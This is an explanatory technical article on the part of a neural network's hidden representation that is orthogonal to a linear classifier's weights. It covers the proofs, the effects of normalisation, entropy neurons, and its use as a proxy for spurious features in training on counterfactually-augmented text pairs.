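# The part of a hidden representation orthogonal to a linear classifier's weights, and its use as a proxy for nuisance features

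## What are label vectors, orthogonal components and nuisance features?

A neural network that sorts inputs into categories usually ends in a linear classifier, a layer that turns a long vector of numbers into one score for each possible label. That vector, written h, is the network's hidden representation of the input, and the scores depend on it along only a few directions. The part of h at right angles to those directions is the orthogonal component, which has no influence on the predicted label. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed using it as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for features of a text that tend to accompany the correct label without being the reason it is correct.

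### From a text to a probability

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification, produces h. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker in front of them. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers mix information between positions, so every output vector depends on the whole text. The output vector at the marker's position is h. A classification head, a small layer on top of the network, uses h to classify the text. Training sets the 768 numbers in h, and none of them has a preassigned meaning.

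The head computes dot products, multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. In another chapter of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a film review using six hand-picked features, including the number of positive words (3, with a weight of 2.5) and the number of negative words (2, with a weight of −5.0). Multiplying all six features by their weights, summing, and adding a constant of 0.1 gives a raw score, or logit, of 0.833. A squashing function converts this into a 70% probability that the review is favourable.

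A classifier with several labels has one weight vector, and so one logit, for each label. Du, Chen and colleagues interpret these weight vectors as representations of the classes in *Explicit Interaction Model towards Text Classification* (2018). They describe the last layer as comparing the text's vector with each class's vector and choosing the class that matches best. Fan and colleagues cite them for this interpretation and call the weight vectors label vectors. If the label vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the product Wh contains all the logits.

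The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. For label k, with label vector wₖ,

p(k) = exp(wₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Logits of 102 and 100 give exactly the same ones, because softmax responds only to the gaps between logits.

### The part that drops out

If a linear classifier has a single weight vector w = (1, 0) and the hidden representation is h = (3, 4), the score is their dot product, 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3. The 4 has no effect on the score, which would still be 3 if h were (3, −100).

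The projection of h onto w is the point closest to h on the line through w, given by ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. In this example it is (3, 0), and subtracting it from h leaves (0, 4). This remainder is orthogonal to w, meaning that its dot product with w is zero, so it adds nothing to the score. It is also longer than the projection, so the part of a representation that doesn't affect the score can be larger than the part that does.

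When there are several label vectors, the line becomes a subspace. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the relevant subspace is the span of the differences between label vectors, called the decision subspace here. The orthogonal component is what remains of h after subtracting its projection onto the decision subspace. A head with two labels has only one difference between label vectors, so it leaves 767 dimensions of a 768-dimensional BERT vector unused. More labels use more dimensions, but seldom all of them. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) trained an image classifier with 192-dimensional representations and 100 labels. Its label differences can span at most 99 dimensions, which leaves at least 93 unused.

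The orthogonal component can include changes to features with nonzero weights if their effects on the score cancel. In the textbook review, suppose the reviewer replaces three neutral words with two positive ones and one negative one. The score changes by 2 × 2.5 − 5.0 = 0. This combined change is therefore orthogonal to the classifier's weights, although it consists of two features with large weights. An orthogonal direction need not correspond to any single thing that a reader would recognise in the text.

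### Three kinds of feature

In the one-line review "Nolan's new film is dull," the word "dull" determines the sentiment label. Replacing it with "gripping" changes the label from negative to positive, regardless of who directed the film or where the review appeared. "Dull" is a causal feature, which means its relation to the label stays the same across settings.

If most reviews of Christopher Nolan's films in a dataset are favourable, the director's name predicts praise in that dataset (Fan and colleagues also use Nolan as their example). But replacing his name with another director's would not turn a bad review into a good one. The name is a correlated, or spurious, feature because it is associated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere.

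A nuisance feature is any variation in the input that should not influence the label, whether or not it correlates with the label in training. Examples include the director's name and the choice between "colour" and "color", though the spelling may not correlate with anything. Some researchers use the term more narrowly; *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), for example, uses it only for features whose relationship with the label changes across settings. The broader definition suits the orthogonal component better, because a direction the classifier ignores could carry either kind of variation.

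Which features count as nuisances depends on what a network's users want it to do, so inspecting the network cannot identify them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The lake behind a bird is irrelevant if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the lake is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is spurious.

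Real classifiers do rely on names. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple word-count classifier to sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" had a strongly positive weight, as did "masterpiece", while "Seagal", the name of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than "failure". To tell genuine words from spurious ones, they searched for pairs of sentences with similar contexts but a different word in the key position. A sentence with "refreshing" was positive and its match with "rare" was negative, whereas a sentence with "spielberg" and its match with "kevin" were both positive. Ordinary words can mislead a classifier too. In the data for a follow-up paper, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), "film" was associated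 with high ratings and "movie" with low ones, and the classifier marked "Really good movie" as negative.

### Why reliance on the name fails

A classifier that relies on the director's name can score well on test reviews from the same source as the training reviews, because the name correlates with sentiment there too. It may fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different source or setting. Suppose that nine in ten training reviews mentioning a director are favourable, but nine in ten reviews of the director's next film are hostile. A classifier that uses only the name would label 90% of the first group correctly, but only 10% of the second.

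Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, proved that this can happen even to a model that makes optimal use of its training data. Their example has a numerical label y, a nuisance z, and two noisy inputs, one centred on y − z and the other on y + z. In training, z tends to equal y, so the second input is roughly 2y and predicts the label very well. In the test setting, z tends to equal −y, so the second input is close to zero whatever the label. The predictor that was optimal in training then does worse than one that ignores the inputs. Adding the two inputs would have cancelled z and given a usable signal in both settings, but nothing in the training data favoured doing so.

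Training sets contain inputs and labels, but rarely any record of which features should be used to predict the labels. The survey on shortcuts adds that models tend to pick up a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one.

### Looking for nuisances inside h

One remedy is to tell the training procedure which feature to disregard, but someone has to know the feature and record it. Puli and colleagues point out that in chest X-rays, traits that come from how a hospital collects images "are rarely recorded in datasets", yet networks learn them easily. Wang and Culotta had people label 200 to 300 words as genuine or spurious, and the word classifier they trained on those labels was moderately to highly accurate. Such labeling is practical for individual words, but much harder for tone, length, or sentence structure, or for a nuisance that nobody has thought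 of.

Correcting a network's outputs does not necessarily remove the shortcut from its representation either. Researchers usually test what h contains with a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen representations to predict a chosen property, such as whether a review names Nolan. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) applied probes to networks trained with several methods intended to reduce reliance on a spurious attribute. Some of these methods had raised accuracy on the group of examples where it was lowest, but the paper found that these gains generally did not correspond to removal of the shortcut from the representation.

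Probes are limited because the researcher must decide in advance which property to probe for, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. The probe also needs examples labelled with that property. A method that could identify the nuisance part of h from the classifier's weights alone would be useful because it would need neither a list of suspected nuisance features nor extra labels.

### The proxy argument

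The orthogonal component is an obvious candidate, since anyone with the weights can compute it. The argument for using it has two steps:

1. The classifier ignores the orthogonal component of h.
2. So that component can stand for the features that ought not to matter.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) explained the reasoning in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, a short conference paper that preceded their longer one. They worked with pairs of texts in which a small edit flips the label, and they assumed that the edit doesn't change the correlated features. In such data the correlated features have little effect on the prediction and the orthogonal component has no effect, so they called the component "an ideal proxy" for those features. They then trained models with a penalty on how much the component differed within each pair.

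Step 1 follows from the definition of the dot product, provided the subspace is correct and h feeds only into the head. One can check it on any trained model by taking a random vector, subtracting its projection onto the decision subspace, adding the remainder to h, and confirming that the probabilities don't change beyond rounding error. If they do, the code has a bug or the subspace is wrong.

Step 2 is an empirical claim that does not follow from the algebra. The orthogonal component and nuisance features both leave the prediction unchanged, but they need not be the same thing. A classifier also ignores any causal feature that it never learned to use. For example, Fan and colleagues argue that models trained on edited pairs neglect the causal features that the editors did not happen to change. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also note that h is not guaranteed to hold any task-relevant information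 beyond what reaches the prediction, so the contents of the ignored part have to be checked case by case.

The claim can also fail in the other direction, when nuisances lie in the part of h that the classifier uses. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after training on possibly biased data, and found that "Spielberg" lay close to words that express real praise. Closeness between words doesn't measure h against the label vectors, but it would be unlikely if the network had learned to ignore the name. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes a family of repair methods based on the premise that networks learn both spurious and genuine features, and that the last layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones.

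Testing step 2 therefore requires inputs for which we already know what should matter. In a set of reviews, for example, one could swap "Nolan" for "Kevin" and measure how far the orthogonal component moves, then swap "dull" for "gripping" and measure again. If the component is a good proxy for nuisance features, it should move after the first swap and barely move after the second.

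## When does the orthogonal component have no effect on the prediction?

Step 1 of the proxy argument is that the orthogonal component of h does not affect the classifier's prediction. The proof is short, but it assumes that the component is orthogonal to the right subspace and that only a linear layer and a softmax come between h and the probabilities. If either assumption fails, removing the component can change the prediction considerably.

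### The proof

Let h have d entries, and let W have K rows, one label vector per row. The row space of W is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding up multiples of the label vectors. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk give the matrix that projects onto it:

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W.

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when WWᵀ has no inverse. With a single label vector, Ph is the projection of h onto the line along that vector.

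Now write h = Ph + r, where r = h − Ph is the remainder. Because r is orthogonal to everything in the row space, it is orthogonal to every label vector. The logit for label k is then

wₖ · h = wₖ · Ph + wₖ · r = wₖ · Ph.

Wh = WPh, so deleting r, doubling it, or replacing it with the remainder of a different input leaves every logit unchanged. This also holds if the head adds a constant to each logit, since the constants don't depend on h.

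Researchers often find the split with a singular value decomposition of W. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the space of h, each with a singular value, the factor by which W stretches or shrinks a move in that direction. The directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) confirmed on image classifiers that moves inside this space left the logits almost unchanged, while random moves of the same length shifted them noticeably.

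### From logits to probabilities

If only the probabilities matter, one can discard slightly more. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(wₖ · h) gives

p(k) = 1 / Σⱼ exp((wⱼ − wₖ) · h),

which contains only differences between label vectors. The reverse also holds, because log(p(j) / p(k)) = (wⱼ − wₖ) · h, so the probabilities fix every logit difference. Two hidden representations therefore give the same probabilities if and only if they differ by a vector orthogonal to all the differences between label vectors. Those differences span the decision subspace, and nothing smaller would do.

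Subtracting one reference label's vector from each of the others gives K − 1 vectors that span the decision subspace, which therefore has at most K − 1 dimensions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, do the same subtraction for language models, where every token in the vocabulary is a label. Stacking the K − 1 vectors into a matrix D and replacing W with D in the formula for P gives the projector.

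The row space and the decision subspace can differ even in two dimensions. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the row space is the whole plane and W has no null space. But moving h along (1, 1) raises both logits equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The decision subspace is the line spanned by w₁ − w₂ = (1, −1). If the head instead converts each logit to a probability separately, for example when a review can have several labels, the row space is the right choice because the logits themselves matter.

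Marconato and colleagues' analysis also implies that a model's predictions do not determine what its orthogonal component contains, or whether it has one. They illustrate this with two models that give identical probabilities, one with three-dimensional representations and the other with two-dimensional ones. In the three-dimensional model, the label differences span only a plane, which leaves one direction unused, while the two-dimensional model has no unused direction.

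### Why one label vector is not enough

A simpler method is to take the part of h orthogonal to one label's weight vector, such as the correct label's, as Fan and colleagues do in their formula. In general, this part does affect the prediction.

With the same w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the representation h = (2, 1) has logits of 2 and 1, so label 1 has a probability of 0.73. The part of h orthogonal to w₁ is (0, 1). Removing it leaves (2, 0), which has logits of 2 and 0, and raises the probability of label 1 to 0.88. The removed part had no effect on label 1's logit, but it supplied all of label 2's, and the softmax probability depends on both logits.

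If we instead project h onto the difference w₁ − w₂ = (1, −1), we get (0.5, −0.5), and the logits become 0.5 and −0.5. Both logits have changed, but the gap between them is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73.

With two labels, the shortcut works if the label vectors point in exactly opposite directions. For example, if w₂ = −w₁, the difference w₁ − w₂ is 2w₁, so any vector orthogonal to w₁ is also orthogonal to the difference. More generally, if r is the part of h orthogonal to w₁, removing it changes the gap between the logits by w₂ · r. This is zero for every h only when w₂ lies on the line through w₁. Two separately trained label vectors need not satisfy that condition, so the angle between them is worth checking.

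When three labels have weight vectors spaced evenly around a plane, removing the part of h orthogonal to one label's vector can change the predicted probabilities. For example, let the vectors be w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). For h = (1, 1), the probabilities are about 0.62, 0.33 and 0.06. Removing the part orthogonal to w₁ leaves (1, 0), and the probabilities become 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15, because the removed part contained everything that distinguished label 2 from label 3. The differences between the three weight vectors span the whole plane, so removing any nonzero part of h changes the probabilities.

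In a 768-dimensional representation with three labels in general position, the part orthogonal to one label vector has 767 dimensions, while the part that has no effect on the softmax output has 766. That one-dimension difference can have a large effect on the prediction. With two labels, both parts have 767 dimensions, but they are different subspaces unless the label vectors lie on the same line through the origin.

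### How many dimensions does the classifier ignore?

The decision subspace has at most K − 1 dimensions, so at least d − K + 1 dimensions of the representation have no effect on the prediction. If that number is zero or negative, there may be no such dimensions.

| Classifier | Dimensions of h (d) | Labels (K) | Ignored dimensions, at least |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, three labels | 768 | 3 | 766 |
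| ResNet50, an image classifier | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| DinoViT, another image classifier | 1,024 | 1,000 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Small, a language model | 768 | 50,257 | 0 |

These numbers are minimums. If some differences between label weight vectors are linear combinations of the others, the decision subspace is smaller and more dimensions have no effect on the prediction. The exact number depends on the trained weights.

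A language model's final layer, often called the unembedding, has one label vector per token. In GPT-2 Small, these 50,257 vectors can easily span all 768 dimensions, so there may be no direction that the layer ignores exactly. Researchers instead use directions with very small singular values, which the layer nearly ignores. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, and they treated the last 12 directions as an "effective null space". For the larger LLaMA2 7B, they used 40 directions, about 1% of the total.

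The proof does not cover directions that are only nearly null. If a direction's singular value is 0.01, moving 100 units along it still shifts the logit vector by a distance of 1. Even a small shift can matter if it affects the right tokens, as Xu (2026) showed in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* for ten language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

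Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the part of h along them with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu did the same in randomly chosen subspaces and rescaled those changes to equal length. The changes along the directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than the random changes did, as the singular values imply. But in every model, they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random changes on average.

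This happens because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on only a few. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the" could plausibly continue with "cup" or "glass". A direction that separates those two words but barely affects the other tokens will have a small singular value, yet moving along it can change which of them is predicted. Consistent with this, the smallest directions contained several times more of the difference between the two leading candidates' vectors than the 5% expected by chance.

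But the effect was uneven across documents. The overall change in probabilities exceeded that of random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and the worst-affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the extra loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability). This may partly explain why other studies that Xu cites found little change in task accuracy or in the ranking of top tokens after removing such directions. Measuring the change in the probabilities themselves, over many inputs, is a safer test of whether a direction affects the prediction.

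### What normalisation changes

Many networks rescale the hidden vector just before the final linear layer. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. A variant called RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean. Both give every vector the same length before applying the learned weights and constants.

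Suppose the vector before rescaling is (3, 4), the difference between two label vectors is (1, 0), and the network rescales every vector to length 5. The vector already has length 5, so rescaling leaves it unchanged and the logit difference is 3. Removing the orthogonal component (0, 4) leaves (3, 0), which the network rescales to (5, 0). The logit difference is now 5, and the probability of the favoured label rises from 95% to 99%.

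In general, let a be the part of the unnormalised vector in the decision subspace, r the part orthogonal to it, c the fixed length, and δ a difference between two label vectors. The logit difference is then

c (δ · a) / √(‖a‖² + ‖r‖²),

where ‖a‖ means the length of a. A longer r shrinks all the logit differences by the same factor. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the labels does not change.

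The removal can also change the ranking when the head adds constants to the logits. If the head in the example adds −4 to the logit difference, the total before the removal is 3 − 4 = −1, and the head predicts label 2. After the removal, the total is 5 − 4 = 1, and the head predicts label 1.

Taking h after the normalisation fixes this, because h is then the vector that W multiplies. The proof applies unchanged, provided that one does not normalise again after removing the orthogonal component. The size of that component can still be related to the prediction, because the total length is fixed and a longer orthogonal component means a shorter component in the decision subspace. With the same difference vector, (3, 4) gives a logit difference of 3 and (4, 3) gives 4. Deleting the second entry changes neither logit difference, yet inputs with a larger second entry get less confident predictions.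 A correlation between the size of the orthogonal component and confidence is therefore not evidence that the head uses that component.

Batch normalisation, another common rescaling step, is easier to handle. After training, it divides by fixed numbers, so we can absorb it into W and use the adjusted label vectors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that LayerNorm can't be absorbed this way, because its divisor depends on the current input.

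Baroni and colleagues also measured the error of a common linear approximation, which estimates how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributes to a logit by treating LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error fell to zero after they removed LayerNorm by replacing each divisor with a constant and fine-tuning the model.

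### Neurons that change confidence through normalisation

Trained language models use this loophole. The last block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains thousands of neurons. Each adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden vector just before the final normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for neurons whose vectors were long but had little direct effect on the logits. They reasoned that such neurons must be useful in some other way, because training penalises large weights.

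They picked out six entropy neurons, a type that earlier researchers had named. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. These neurons' vectors lay almost entirely within the effective null space.

Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which blocks any effect that passes through the rescaling. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, blocking the rescaling removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. In LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, they found neurons that changed the entropy of the predictions but seldom the top token, as the formula above would suggest.

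One of these neurons is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and during the copy they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident that the repetition will continue. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons also help regulate how much a model copies from its context.

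Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm provide a stronger test, because the proposed mechanism no longer exists in them. Fixing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was weaker but still present in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning and kept LayerNorm, so fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling the entropy neurons is not the only cause.

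Entropy neurons do not seem to explain every difference in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base language models with versions trained further, which often differ in confidence. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference. However, it identified and compared the neurons by their weights, so it could have missed a change in how strongly they activate.

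Models can also adjust their confidence directly, through directions that the unembedding does use. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that shift predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this behaviour to a single direction in the space of h. Moving along it raises the logits of common tokens, and models rely on it most when the context offers few clues. The paper splits h into a part along this direction and an orthogonal remainder, which the model uses to fit its prediction to the context. The orthogonal component therefore has a large effect on the prediction here. As with the single label vector, whether the component can be ignored depends on which subspace it is orthogonal to.

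### Why the proof stops at the last layer

In an earlier layer, the component orthogonal to the decision subspace can still affect the prediction. This component can be computed if the layer's vector has the same number of entries as h, but W doesn't multiply that vector directly. Later layers process it first, and they can move information from the orthogonal part into the part that W uses.

If the layers between the representation and the classifier were linear, with a combined matrix M, the directions that don't affect the prediction would be the null space of WM instead of W. Real networks include nonlinear steps, which no single matrix can represent. Suppose an earlier layer produces (x, y), the next layer computes x + max(0, y), and the head uses the result as its score. Changing y from −1 to −2 has no effect on the score, but changing it from −1 to 2 raises it by 2. The effect of changing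 y depends on its current value, so the directions that don't affect the prediction no longer form a fixed subspace. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the final block for a similar reason, since the output of those neurons goes straight to the last normalisation and the unembedding.

The first layer of a network can also have an exact null space. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and pass each patch through a linear layer. A colour patch of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. One of the models reduces these to 384, which leaves a null space of 2,688 dimensions. Any change to the image within that space leaves the layer's output the same, so it can't affect the prediction.

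For the nonlinear blocks that follow, they searched for approximate equivalents. Using about 9,500 training images, they looked for a vector that they could add to a block's input with as little effect as possible on the final output, and they rewarded longer vectors so that the search would not simply return zero. They also proved that a self-attention layer has at least one exact vector of this kind if its weight matrices satisfy three conditions. The evidence for vectors found by search comes only from the images used to find and test them, whereas adding a vector from the null space of W leaves Wh unchanged for every possible h.

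Directions that barely change the logits at the last layer can still affect the prediction through earlier layers. Xu cites a 2024 study by Nicola Cancedda in which removing the unembedding's smallest singular directions at intermediate layers increased the loss. The removal disrupted attention sinks, which are tokens that many attention heads concentrate on, often the first in a text.

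## How was the orthogonal component used as a stand-in for correlated features?

Fan and colleagues trained on pairs of texts, each made up of a text and an edited copy with a different label. They added a penalty to the loss that grows as the orthogonal components of the two texts differ more.

### Pairs that differ by a small edit

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit film reviews to flip their sentiment, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic, partly by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". Such pairs of original and edited texts are called counterfactually-augmented data.

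If a director's name appears in both the favourable and the unfavourable version of a review, it can't help a classifier tell them apart. Simple word-based classifiers trained only on the original reviews associated "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The editors left such words in place while flipping the labels, so the associations were reversed in the edited reviews. When Kaushik and colleagues combined the two sets, these words stopped predicting sentiment.

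They also made pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Workers edited the premise to fit each of the other two labels, and separately did the same with the hypothesis, so each original example gained four edited versions.

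Training on the pairs improved sentiment accuracy on data from other sources. When half of BERT's 3,400 training reviews were edited, rather than none, its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

### Why the pairs helped less than expected

For inference, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that the edited data gave no advantage over unedited data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, they trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 inference examples from Kaushik and colleagues, and separately on 8,300 ordinary examples from SNLI, the dataset that supplied the originals. They tested both models on MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources than SNLI's image captions. The edited data did beat the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits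 were useful as extra data, but unedited examples were just as useful.

On a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained on edited data did worse than the models trained on either unedited set. The added phrase contains a negation but does not change the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction.

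Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, later confirmed that contradictions made up a larger share of the examples with negated hypotheses once the edits were included. They also offered a more general explanation for the disappointing results. Suppose the premise is about a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same in both versions and looks as uninformative as a director's name.

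Joshi and He showed that, in a simple linear model, pairs recover the ideal classifier if the edits change all the causal features. If the edits change only some of them, the pairs can be worse than no edits. Under their simplifying assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the causal signal, measured by the squared distance between class averages.

They then tested the idea by training RoBERTa on one type of edit and evaluating it on others. A model trained on pairs in which the editor had only inserted words was 79.3% accurate on new pairs of that type, but 55.0% accurate on pairs that differed by a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples scored 69.3% on the negation pairs. With the total number of examples fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training data covered more types of edit. The effect on MultiNLI accuracy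 also depended on the starting model. Training on the pairs changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Fan and colleagues similarly concluded that a model trained on pairs uses only the causal features that the editors changed, a problem they called myopia. They divided the content of a text into edited causal features, unedited causal features and correlated features. With support from an analysis of a linear classifier, they argued that training on pairs suppresses both the unedited causal features and the correlated features.

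They expected the problem to be smaller in sentiment analysis because they thought a review has fewer causal features. Even so, editors could choose which parts of a review to change. When two workers edited the same review in Kaushik and colleagues' data, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average.

Fan and colleagues found errors that fit the diagnosis. One test sentence began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A RoBERTa model trained on original reviews rated it positive with 99% confidence, while one trained on pairs rated it negative with 52% confidence. Editors mostly change words, so training on pairs does little to teach a model how "but" affects a sentence. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this kind of error occurs.

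### The two added terms

The method, called ECF for "extract more complete causal features", adds two terms to the usual prediction loss:

L = L_P + α L_IRM + β L_OCD.

L_P is the prediction loss, L_OCD is the orthogonal component distance penalty, and α and β are weights. L_IRM comes from Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in several training environments. Fan and colleagues treat the original texts as one environment and the edited texts as the other. The training code multiplies the model's outputs by a number fixed at 1 and computes, for each environment, the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed. L_IRM is the sum of the squares of these two rates.

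The IRM term is intended to counter myopia by recovering unedited causal features from the originals, but it may not be able to. An edit flips the label and leaves those features unchanged, so a feature associated with "positive" among the originals is associated with "negative" among the edits. The same is true of correlated features, so looking for relations that hold in both environments gives no reason to keep the unedited causal features and discard the correlated ones.

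L_OCD addresses a different problem. Ideally, both texts of a pair have the same correlated features, but the network may represent those features differently in each text because h depends on the whole text. If the representation of "Nolan" shifts when "dull" becomes "gripping", the shift itself could help predict the label. Fan and colleagues therefore wanted to force the correlated features of the two texts to match.

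The original and edited texts may themselves differ in more than the intended feature. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both sets had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the editing must have changed something besides sentiment.

To match the correlated features, Fan and colleagues needed to find them in h, but they saw no way to separate them from the causal ones. They used the orthogonal component as a proxy because, they argued, correlated features also have little effect on predictions in paired data. They acknowledged that an untrained classifier might identify the wrong directions, but expected the prediction loss and the penalty to gradually correct it through "a positive feedback process", though they did not measure whether this happened.

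By their own account, unedited causal features also have little effect on predictions in paired data, so by the same argument the orthogonal component would be an equally good proxy for them. In the inference example, the number of children stays the same when the verb changes, just as the name "Nolan" does in an edited review, so the penalty cannot treat the two differently.

### What the formula projects onto

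In the printed formula, h⊥ is the part of h orthogonal to the vector for the text's own label. The edited text has a different label, so its component h*⊥ is orthogonal to a different label vector. The penalty is the squared distance between the two components, ‖h⊥ − h*⊥‖².

The part of the representation orthogonal to a single label vector is guaranteed to have no effect on the prediction only if all the label vectors lie on one line. The diagram that Fan and colleagues use to explain the method shows a two-label classifier that meets this condition. When the label vectors don't lie on one line, the penalty can be positive when it should be zero.

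Suppose that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and that a pair of texts has the representations h = (2, 1) and h* = (1, 2). The difference h − h* is (1, −1), which equals w₁ − w₂, the direction the classifier uses. The two texts therefore have the same orthogonal component in the strict sense, (1.5, 1.5). But the formula gives h⊥ = (0, 1) and h*⊥ = (1, 0), so the penalty is 2.

The penalty can also be zero when the parts that the classifier ignores differ. If h = (3, 0) and h* = (0, 7), each representation lies along its own label vector, so the penalty is zero, but the classifier ignores (1.5, 1.5) in h and (3.5, 3.5) in h*. In general, the penalty is zero only when h = a w₁ + v and h* = b w₂ + v, where a and b are any numbers and v is orthogonal to both label vectors.

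How much this matters for sentiment depends on the angle between the trained label vectors, which the papers do not report. If the head has two rows, the prediction loss gives them equal and opposite updates, so they become nearly opposite only once training has moved them far from their random starting values. A head with a single weight vector would avoid the problem. Natural language inference has three labels, so avoiding the problem there would require all three vectors to lie on one line, which is very unlikely. If the code followed the printed formula, the penalty in the inference experiments also acted on a part of h that affects the prediction.

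### When the penalty is zero

The intended penalty is easier to analyse if both texts share one projection. Let d = h − h* be the difference between the two representations, and let P be the projection onto the decision subspace. Then

‖(h − Ph) − (h* − Ph*)‖² = ‖d − Pd‖² = ‖d‖² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between d and the decision subspace. For two labels, that subspace is the line along w₁ − w₂. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when d lies along this line, so that everything the edit changes in h is something the classifier uses. For example, if w₁ − w₂ = (1, 0) and d = (3, 4), the penalty is 4² = 16, and it falls to zero if d becomes (3, 0).

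Anything h and h* share cancels in the subtraction. If both reviews mention Nolan and the network represents the name identically in both, the name adds nothing to the penalty, whether its representation lies in the orthogonal component or along the classifier's direction. So a penalty of zero doesn't mean that the network has removed the name from h or that the classifier ignores it in new reviews.

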